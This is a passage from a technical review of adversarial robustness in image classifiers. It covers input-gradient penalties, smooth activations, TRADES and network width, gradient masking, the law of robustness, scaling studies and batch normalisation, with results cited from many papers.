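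The penalty also avoided a failure that affects adversarial training with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, the kind that needs the least computation. That method relies on the same first-order approximation, but it trains on the perturbed image instead of penalising the input gradient. On Swin-B it kept up with the penalty until about epoch 43 and then collapsed. By epoch 57, the network still classified 52% of images correctly under the single-step attack, but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD, because it had learned to resist little beyond the particular perturbation used in training. The gradient penalty showed no such collapse over 100 epochs.

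The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but the comparison is less convincing because the adversarially trained baseline is weak. With an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. The adversarially trained network scored 48.85% against PGD, whereas Rice and colleagues obtained about 53% with an 18-layer network and early stopping, although their attack had different settings.

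### Replacing ReLU with GELU

Swin-B differs from older networks in many ways besides its activation function. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced every ReLU with GELU or with SiLU, another smooth function. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs and did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained two copies of each network for 50 epochs with batch normalisation held fixed, one with the gradient penalty and the other with adversarial training. The loss and the penalty each had a weight of 0.5.

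| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23.2 points with the input-gradient penalty and by 1.0 point with adversarial training. With GELU, the penalty's robust accuracy was within 2.7 points of adversarial training's, so earlier researchers' disappointing results may have been due more to their networks than to the penalty.

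The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% shows that it failed to learn the task under this penalty. A weaker penalty would probably have let it learn, but with less robustness, and the comparison does not show how robust it could then have been. The researchers also used one recipe and the same random seed throughout, but the 23-point gap is far larger than changing the seed usually produces.

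Xie, Tan and colleagues had already reported gains from smooth activation functions in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), and the results in the lower half of the table are consistent with this. However, smoothness does not guarantee greater robustness. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the network with ReLU was more robust than the one with tanh, which is smooth everywhere, although the two networks had different weight decay.

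### Why the kink matters

A network with one hidden unit shows the problem. Let its output be f(x) = 2φ(x + b), where φ is the activation function and b is a trainable bias. Its slope with respect to x is 2φ′(x + b). Suppose x = 1 and b = −0.5, so the unit receives 0.5.

With ReLU, the slope is 2 and stays there as b decreases until b passes −1, where the unit switches off and the slope drops to 0. Lowering b far enough would therefore remove the penalty entirely, but the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent on the penalty does not change b. With GELU, the slope at the same point is 1.73, and lowering b by 0.1 reduces it to 1.61, so the derivative is nonzero and gradient descent can reduce the penalty by lowering b.

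In a deep ReLU network, the penalty still has a useful derivative with respect to the weights, since they multiply the signal directly, but this derivative contains no information about units switching on or off. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note more generally that a ReLU network's gradient is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a penalty made from it is not guaranteed to work. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it uses only first derivatives.

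Etmann had studied the same jumps five years earlier and concluded that they were not a serious problem in practice. Training uses the average penalty over a batch of images. Each image has its jumps at different weight values, so averaging turns a few large jumps into many small ones and makes the loss surface smoother. He illustrated this with a tiny network fitted to a sine curve. He was right about the surface, but backpropagation still assigns a derivative of zero to every jump, so the computed gradient can differ from the real slope of the smoothed surface. The failed ResNet-50 was trained with batches of 256 images, so averaging on that scale did not prevent the failure.

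*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a classifier with GELU for the same reason. The paper concerns classifiers that rely on features which merely happen to accompany the right answer. Its training method is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian and the curvature along those features, and with ReLU the curvature part would be zero almost everywhere.

### Choosing the optimiser and the strength

A smooth activation function was necessary for the penalty to work, but not sufficient. The size of the input gradient changes drastically at the start of training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that performance crashed, even on networks with smooth activations, if the learning rate was too high at this stage or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight. They used AdamW, a version of Adam, and increased the weight of the penalty gradually over the first five epochs. On Swin-B, they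 also halved the learning rate of the adversarial training recipe. Pang and colleagues had found that Adam made PGD training on CIFAR-10 worse, so a developer who reused the usual settings from that work could easily have concluded that the gradient penalty was useless.

The penalty's strength was easier to find. If the first-order estimate were exact, L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ would be the worst-case loss, so the loss and the penalty would need equal weights. The ResNet-50 experiments used equal weights, and the main Swin-B experiment weighted the penalty 1.5 times as heavily as the loss.

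In a further sweep, the researchers fine-tuned the penalised Swin-B for 30 epochs with different weights on the loss and the penalty, always adding up to 2. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 (the main setting) to 1.4 increased robust accuracy from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest value in the sweep but still 3.6 points below adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 77.78% to 76.20% (76.28% in the figure caption), a loss of more than 1.5 points for each point of robust accuracy gained.

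### A worked estimate

The first-order formula predicts the rise in the loss from a measured gradient. On 10,000 ImageNet validation images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the L1 norm of the gradient averaged 3,892 for an ordinarily trained Swin-B and 37.42 for an adversarially trained one. They do not state whether they took these gradients with respect to original pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, or normalised pixels, as in their training objective. The choice changes the predicted rise by a factor of more than four.

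On the original scale, the predicted rise for the adversarially trained network at a budget of 4/255 is

37.42 × 4/255 = 0.59

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so a rise of 0.59 multiplies that probability by 0.56. This would reduce a probability of 80% to 44%. On the normalised scale, the loss rises by 37.42 × 0.070, or 2.6, which would reduce the probability from 80% to 6%.

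For the ordinary network, the predicted rise in loss is 61 on the original scale and 271 on the normalised one. On either scale, the formula predicts that changing every pixel by less than half a level out of 255 would raise the average loss by 6.9, which is the loss from guessing at random among 1,000 classes. This fits the network's robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 1/255.

The gradient norm also differs greatly between images. For the adversarially trained network, it averaged 10.96 on images where 10 steps of PGD failed and 75.90 on images where they succeeded. The size of the input gradient is therefore related to the vulnerability of individual images as well as of whole networks.

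### Where the first-order estimate breaks down

The estimate uses the slope at the clean image, but the slope can change before the attacker reaches the edge of the budget. The next term in the expansion is ½ δᵀHδ, where the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. For the penalised Swin-B, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction averaged 0.79. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 inputs by 4/255 has a squared length of about 37, so the second-order term could reach ½ × 0.79 × 37, or about 15. The true effect may be much smaller, since the attack direction need not be the most curved one, but a small gradient at the clean image cannot guarantee robustness over the whole budget.

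Measurements along the attack direction support this. At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and similar maximum curvature, 0.79 in one and 0.75 in the other. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then moved 1,000 images step by step towards their attacked versions. The curvature of the penalised network rose sharply a short distance from the clean image, and its gradient and loss soon exceeded those of the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training controls the loss away from the clean image directly, whereas the penalty controls it only through the slope at the clean image. This difference probably explains much of the remaining gap in robust accuracy.

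One possible remedy is to measure the gradient away from the clean image. Adding random noise to the images and fine-tuning for 10 more epochs raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Starting from the adversarially trained network and applying the penalty at attacked images gave 56.49%, barely above that network's original 56.12%. This second approach also brings back the attack that the penalty was meant to avoid.

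Penalising the curvature itself would also be slow. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) studied attributions, which are maps of the pixels that most influenced a decision. In its experiments, training with an explicit curvature penalty often took about four times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial training of Swin-B with three PGD steps had about the same overhead, so a curvature penalty that slowed training by a similar factor would save no time over it.

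The first-order formula also leaves out the gradient's direction, since it includes only the L1 norm. Yet Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made a Swin-B fairly robust by training the gradient of a likely class's score to line up with the edges in the image, without penalising its size. The model reached 35.02% robust accuracy and 76.80% clean accuracy. The training may have shrunk the gradient as a side effect, so the result does not prove that direction matters independently. The method was also fragile. When they aligned the gradient's absolute values instead, the network met the target with gradients whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust.

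### Jacobian penalties in 2025 and 2026

No independent group appears to have retested the 2024 ImageNet result. Recent work on related penalties has used other networks, datasets and tests.

The closest paper is *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025), which penalises the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian. This norm is the length of the longest gradient of any output score, so the penalty acts on whichever score is most sensitive to the input. A new estimator avoids computing the full Jacobian, and the penalty adds almost no training time if it is updated only once every few steps. It improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and PGD for a WideResNet-16-10 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. These datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, and both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack.

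*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) explains why a developer should not try to drive the Jacobian to zero. Near a given image, a ReLU network's scores equal the Jacobian times the pixels, plus a constant for each class. If the Jacobian were zero, the scores would be just these constants, which weight decay keeps small. The paper uses this argument to show that a classifier with a comfortable margin must have a non-zero Jacobian, and reports that classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse. A useful penalty has to leave the network sensitive to the features that distinguish the classes.

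*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) applies the penalty inside the network, to each layer separately. It multiplies the squared slope of each unit's activation function by the sum of that unit's squared incoming weights. In 960 training runs on small, fully connected networks, average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.36% with a penalty on the input gradient and 76.27% with no regularisation. DREG had the best result on four of eight datasets with GELU and five with Swish (another name for SiLU), but on only two with ReLU. The penalty's strength was the same in every run, which is convenient for developers. However, the only disturbances in the data were wrong labels and random noise, and Martnishn cautions against extending the findings to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

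## The TRADES penalty and the width of the network

An input-gradient penalty is computed only at the clean image. TRADES, one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training, penalises the change in a network's output between a clean image and an attacked one. The strength of this penalty, β, sets how much clean accuracy the developer gives up for stability, and the best value of β depends on the network's width.

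### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting up the robust error, which is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under attack. The natural error is the share that it gets wrong even without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. No input counts towards both, so

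robust error = natural error + boundary error

The top-ranked model on RobustBench has a natural error of 6.32% and a robust error of 26.29%. Its boundary error is therefore 19.97%, about three quarters of the robust error.

Reducing either natural or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the correct label flips at intervals of length ε. With ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes, alternately negative and positive. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly has no natural error, but every input lies within 0.1 of a stripe of the other class, so an attacker can change every answer and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answers.

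### The loss

Training can't minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces each with a smooth quantity and minimises the average, over the training data, of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a list of probabilities q departs from another list p:

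KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the lists p and q are identical. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β and note that p and q can be swapped. For each image, the algorithm adds a little random noise, takes several PGD steps that increase the divergence, and then updates the weights using both terms. Without the noise, the attack could not start, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero.

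Suppose that a network with two classes gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for a clean image of the first class and (0.6, 0.4) for the attacked version. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

and the clean loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. At β = 1 the total is 0.332, of which the penalty makes up 68%. At β = 6 the total is 1.463 and the penalty makes up 93%.

A more cautious network might give (0.6, 0.4) for the clean image and (0.55, 0.45) for the attacked one. Its clean loss is much higher, at 0.511, but its divergence is only 0.005, so the total is 0.516 at β = 1 and 0.541 at β = 6. Training would favour the confident network when β is below about 1.8 and the cautious one when β is above that. Plain PGD training uses only the loss on the attacked image, so it would always favour the confident network, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.6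 under attack, compared with 0.55 for the cautious one. The TRADES penalty rewards a network for giving similar outputs on the clean and attacked images, whether or not its answer is right.

Since the penalty does not involve the label, it can also use unlabelled images. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for such images compares the network's output under attack with the prediction of an ordinarily trained network.

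Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two-class problems, a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no bound of the same kind can be tighter for every data distribution. When they trained a small network to tell handwritten ones from threes, the bound exceeded the measured error by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. The proof assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, which a few steps of PGD cannot guarantee. They extended the loss to more than two classes by analogy.

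The search for a bad perturbation is essential to making the network robust. Zhang and colleagues also tried an older penalty of similar form that compares each image with a randomly perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10 it gave 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy.

### How the strength changes the result

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. The table shows the results for seven of those values of β.

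| β | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.53 | 91.31 |
| 0.4 | 41.50 | 87.91 |
| 1 | 44.68 | 87.01 |
| 2 | 48.22 | 85.22 |
| 3 | 49.67 | 83.82 |
| 4 | 50.25 | 82.90 |
| 5 | 50.64 | 81.72 |

Each further increase in β gains less robust accuracy relative to the clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10 gains 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 4 to 5 gains 0.4 and loses 1.2. On MNIST, the easier dataset, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole sweep. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to β between 1 and 10, but their sweep stops at 5, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 6 points between 1 and 5.

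The main TRADES experiments used a WideResNet-34-10 with two values of β. The network had a clean accuracy of 88.64% and a robust accuracy of 49.14% at β = 1, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Most later work used β = 6. AutoAttack, a later evaluation, lowered the published model's measured robust accuracy to 53.08%. Pang and colleagues showed that TRADES also depends heavily on weight decay.

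### Runs that only look robust

In some training runs, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is far larger. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed between runs. One network had an ordinary gap, with a robust accuracy of 24.41% under 10 steps of PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone, which uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15%, a clear sign of gradient masking. Choosing between the two runs by PGD accuracy would therefore select the less robust network.

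To find out when this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was as follows.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
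| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at β = 3, even with the smallest batches, but not at β = 1. Runs were more likely to fail on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one run in six failed at β = 1 and none failed at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs failed at β = 3.

The learning rate stayed constant in all these runs, but developers normally lower it during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it on CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 still failed, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack, but none failed at β = 3 or β = 6. Published results for CIFAR-10 with β = 6 are therefore probably sound. The risk is greatest when a developer lowers β to preserve clean accuracy on a dataset with many classes.

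Li and colleagues blame the failure on the divergence term. It compares two outputs of the same network, so the network can reduce it by making gradient-based attacks less effective without becoming more robust. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones. Just as the failure began, the gradient of the divergence term with respect to the weights spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. Logit pairing, an older defence, also pulled clean and attacked outputs together, and researchers abandoned it because of gradient masking.

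Some failing runs recovered without help, apparently after a difficult batch caused a large change in the weights. Li and colleagues based a remedy on this. After each epoch, they estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget from the point where the attack stopped. The estimate is close to zero if the attack has converged. If it exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the seeds that had failed, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of normal runs.

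### Why wider networks need a larger β

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured stability separately from accuracy. They define perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every perturbation within the budget, whether or not that label is correct. A network that labels every image "cat" has 100% stability but only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its predicted label is both correct and stable.

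The table shows results under a 20-step PGD attack for 34-layer WideResNets trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The networks were 1, 5 and 10 times the basic width, and each width was trained three times at each of six values of β from 6 to 21. The table includes only the smallest, best and largest β for each width. All stages of a network had the same width factor, although dividing the width unevenly can also affect robustness.

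| Width factor | β | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 1 | 21 | 68.95 | 75.17 | 46.26 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 5 | 21 | 79.25 | 74.15 | 55.31 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |
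| 10 | 21 | 81.74 | 72.11 | 56.07 |

At β = 6, widening the network raised clean accuracy and lowered stability. Between width factors 5 and 10 these effects cancelled out, so the extra width seemed useless. When β was tuned separately for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Zhang and colleagues had tuned β on an 18-layer network and used the same value for a much wider one, which lost about 2 points as a result.

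A larger β helps less under FAB and Square Attack than under PGD. Raising it from 6 to 18 on the widest network added 2.1 points under PGD in a separate test, but 1.4 under FAB and 0.4 under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, the same change added 2.5 points under PGD and 1.8 under FAB. For the narrowest network, choosing a β of 6, 9 or 12 changed the result by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, so the best β for that network is unclear.

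Wu and colleagues explained the loss of stability using the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget around an image. They proved that this slope is at most proportional to the square root of the width in fully connected ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Under this bound, a network ten times as wide could be about three times as steep, but need not be. Measurements during TRADES training on CIFAR-10 give more direct evidence, since the largest input gradient that the attack encountered was generally greater in wider networks.

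Wu and colleagues also found a way to set β without a full search on the wide network. They first tune β on a very narrow network and record ζ (zeta), the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty at the end of training. While training the wide network, they adjust β at each step to keep the same ratio:

βₜ = max(βₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × (ζ − clean loss / penalty), 0)

If the penalty is too large relative to the clean loss, the bracket is positive and β rises. Tuning a network of half the basic width took 18 GPU hours and gave β = 6 and ζ = 30. The rule then set β to 9.12, 14.37 and 16.43 for width factors of 1, 5 and 10, compared with 9, 12 and 18 from the manual search. Robust accuracy matched the manual search at every width. For the widest network, the rule took 50 GPU hours, including the initial tuning, and the manual search took 192.

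Under AutoAttack, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model. Wu and colleagues took the TRADES figure from the leaderboard, so differences in other training settings may account for part of the gap.

### The dispute over a trade-off

The striped example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it depends on opposite classes lying side by side. If every pair of classes is more than twice the budget apart, a classifier can in principle label every image correctly and keep those labels stable within the budget. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Yang and colleagues that a function with a small local Lipschitz constant can be both accurate and robust on such data. Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict seen in practice to training methods that don't make networks smooth enough, or to poor generalisation. According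 to Wu and colleagues' summary, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* traces the conflict in linear regression to too many parameters and too little data.

Wu and colleagues argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and their results support this. At every width, a larger β raised stability and lowered clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. In the narrowest network, increasing β from 9 to 21 reduced clean accuracy by 4.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.8.

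A wider network can improve both clean and robust accuracy. With the best β at each width, increasing the width factor from 1 to 10 raised each by 8.4 points. For a fixed network and dataset, the developer still has to trade one kind of accuracy for the other, but a larger network or more data can make better combinations of the two possible.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a model needs to be large to fit its training data smoothly. Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd if each point consists of d numbers.

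Let p be the number of parameters and σ² the noise level, meaning the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot explain. If a function f has a mean squared error on the training data that is below σ² by at least γ, then with high probability

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ roughly (γ/σ) × √(nd/p)

The bound √(nd/p) omits constants and logarithmic factors. When the number of parameters p equals the number of data points n, the bound is √d, where d is the input dimension. This is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. The bound falls to 1 only when p reaches nd. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves it.

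The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. Its chance of fitting all n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of bounded size can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

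Bubeck and Sellke's theorem requires the inputs to follow a distribution with isoperimetry, or a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. It also requires that the labels contain noise and that small changes in the parameters produce limited changes in the function. The bound measures input changes by their Euclidean length, not by the largest change to a single pixel, and applies to functions with a single numerical output.

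Even where these assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that a large network will be robust. With n(d + 1) parameters a smooth fit exists, but training may not find it, and wider networks in Wu and colleagues' experiments were less stable at a fixed β. The theorem also concerns error on training data, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping is a way round the law, because the theorem does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise, and they cite the results of Rice and colleagues in support. Training a large network and then a small one to imitate it does not avoid the law.

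Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion that they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 ways. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust network needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension in the thousands and predicted 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had at most 1 billion. They also cite an estimated effective dimension of about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million, but they note that such estimates may be too low for this purpose.

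Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for other input distributions, dependent data points and models with several outputs, which brings the theory closer to classifiers. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and concludes that more data makes a smooth fit harder. Its bound grows as n to the power 1/d, so for images with d = 3,072, doubling the number of images raises the bound by only about 0.02%.

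Bubeck and Sellke had called the connection between their law and performance on new data under attack a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up by looking at the gap between the worst-case loss on new data and on training data. Let ρ be the attacker's budget, measured as a Euclidean length. For a function that fits the training data below the noise level by γ, they show that

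gap ≥ σ² − (√(σ² − γ) + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.04, γ = 0.03 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. The gap arises because a function cannot predict the noise in new labels, so its loss on them is at least σ², while an attack on the training data can raise the loss of a smooth function only a little. From this gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that again grows as n to the power 1/d. For functions with a small loss, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. These results connect the two notions of robustness mathematically, but they give no usable estimate of how robust a particular network will be.

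### Scaling up

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with size and data. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. To the results they fitted the formula

loss = A/Nʳ + B/Dˢ + E

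where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the images are. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

When the images are realistic, a developer with more computation should increase the number of parameters and the number of images at about the same rate. Ten times the computation means about three times as many parameters and slightly over three times as many images. When the images are poor, a larger share of the computation should go into parameters. By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images scored 71.59%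 under AutoAttack, about a point higher. A model scaled up further scored 73.71% and leads RobustBench.

All the networks were trained with TRADES at β = 5. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the widest ones might have done better with a larger β, in which case the formula understates the benefit of size. But the best β could be different with so much more data.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the record model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training method or architecture would change the curve, but the result suggests that scaling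 current methods will not be enough.

Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model had misclassified. Assuming they would get all the other images right, they averaged 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling. They judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had left no recognisable object or had produced a convincing picture of the wrong class. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human average is 96.46%.

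Only three people were tested, all from the same laboratory, so the agreement between the human average and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because a network that classifies them as people do is marked wrong. Preliminary results from the same study indicate that attacks during training can also create invalid images, in which case adversarial training would teach a network to label a picture "horse" when it no longer shows one.

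## Batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to make training faster, and the layer soon became standard in image networks, including ResNets and WideResNets. Researchers began to study its effect on robustness only once most of the networks they were trying to defend contained it.

### What the layer computes

The layer treats each unit (or each channel, in an image network) separately. Let h₁ to h_B be one unit's values for the B images in a batch. The layer computes their mean μ and variance σ², then replaces each value with

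γ(hᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

Training adjusts γ and β, which rescale and shift the result (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The small constant c prevents division by zero.

Suppose a unit has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 for four images. With γ = 1, β = 0 and c negligible, the layer turns them into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Replacing the fourth image with one whose value is 10 would change the third image's result from 0 to −0.28. During training, an image's output therefore depends on which other images happen to be in its batch. This randomness has a regularising effect and improves accuracy on new data, as *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) notes. The method has no λ to tune, though the batch size affects how noisy the mean and variance are.

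At test time, the layer normally uses running averages of μ and σ² from training, so that a prediction doesn't depend on the other images being processed. Each unit then has a fixed slope of γ/√(σ² + c). If a unit's values had a standard deviation of only 0.1 during training, its slope is about 10 when γ = 1, so the layer magnifies any perturbation reaching it about tenfold.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation sped up training because each layer no longer had to keep adapting to shifts in the outputs of earlier layers. Later researchers credited a smoother loss surface, and the mechanism is still not fully clear. Early adversarial training used small models without batch normalisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended adding it when scaling adversarial training up to ImageNet.

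### Ordinarily trained networks

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks with and without batch normalisation, using no adversarial training. They mostly used VGG, a plain convolutional design that predates batch normalisation and so works without it. For ImageNet, they downloaded public VGG models in both versions. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD, except on MNIST, where they used 100 steps of a closely related attack.

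| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy without / with the layer (%) | Accuracy under attack without / with the layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6 / 94.5 | 27.1 / 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 (top five) | 90.4 / 91.5 | 32.8 / 22.0 |
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 98.0 / 97.9 | 66.7 / 22.9 |

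In the ImageNet row, an answer counts as correct if the true class has one of the network's five highest scores. In the WideResNet row, the network "without" batch normalisation still has one such layer near the output and uses a special initialisation called Fixup, so this comparison isolates the effect of batch normalisation less well than the others.

Ordinarily trained networks usually have no robust accuracy, and these networks score above zero because the attack budgets are small. Galloway and colleagues set the budgets on normalised pixels, and on the usual scale they come to about 4/255 for SVHN, 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6/255 for ImageNet. They say they did not intend a formal security evaluation. The results show that batch normalisation makes an undefended network easier to attack, but not that removing it would protect the network at the standard budget of 8/255.

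Batch normalisation allows a higher learning rate, which might have made up for the lost robustness. Galloway and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising the initial rate from 0.01 to 0.1 for the normalised networks and training both kinds for longer. VGG8's accuracy under attack was still 55.6% without batch normalisation and 40.6% with it.

Galloway and colleagues also looked for gradient masking by computing attacks on one ImageNet network and applying them to another. A normalised VGG-11 classified 42.4% of images correctly when attacked with perturbations from an unnormalised one. In the opposite direction, the unnormalised network scored 58.8%. They take this to confirm that the normalised network is weaker, but the two directions use different attacks as well as different targets. With perturbations from the unnormalised VGG-11, a normalised VGG-16 scored 49.6% and an unnormalised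 one 43.8%. With perturbations from the normalised VGG-11, the normalised VGG-16 scored 54.1% and the unnormalised one 61.6%. Attacks seem to transfer best between networks of the same kind, which makes this check inconclusive.

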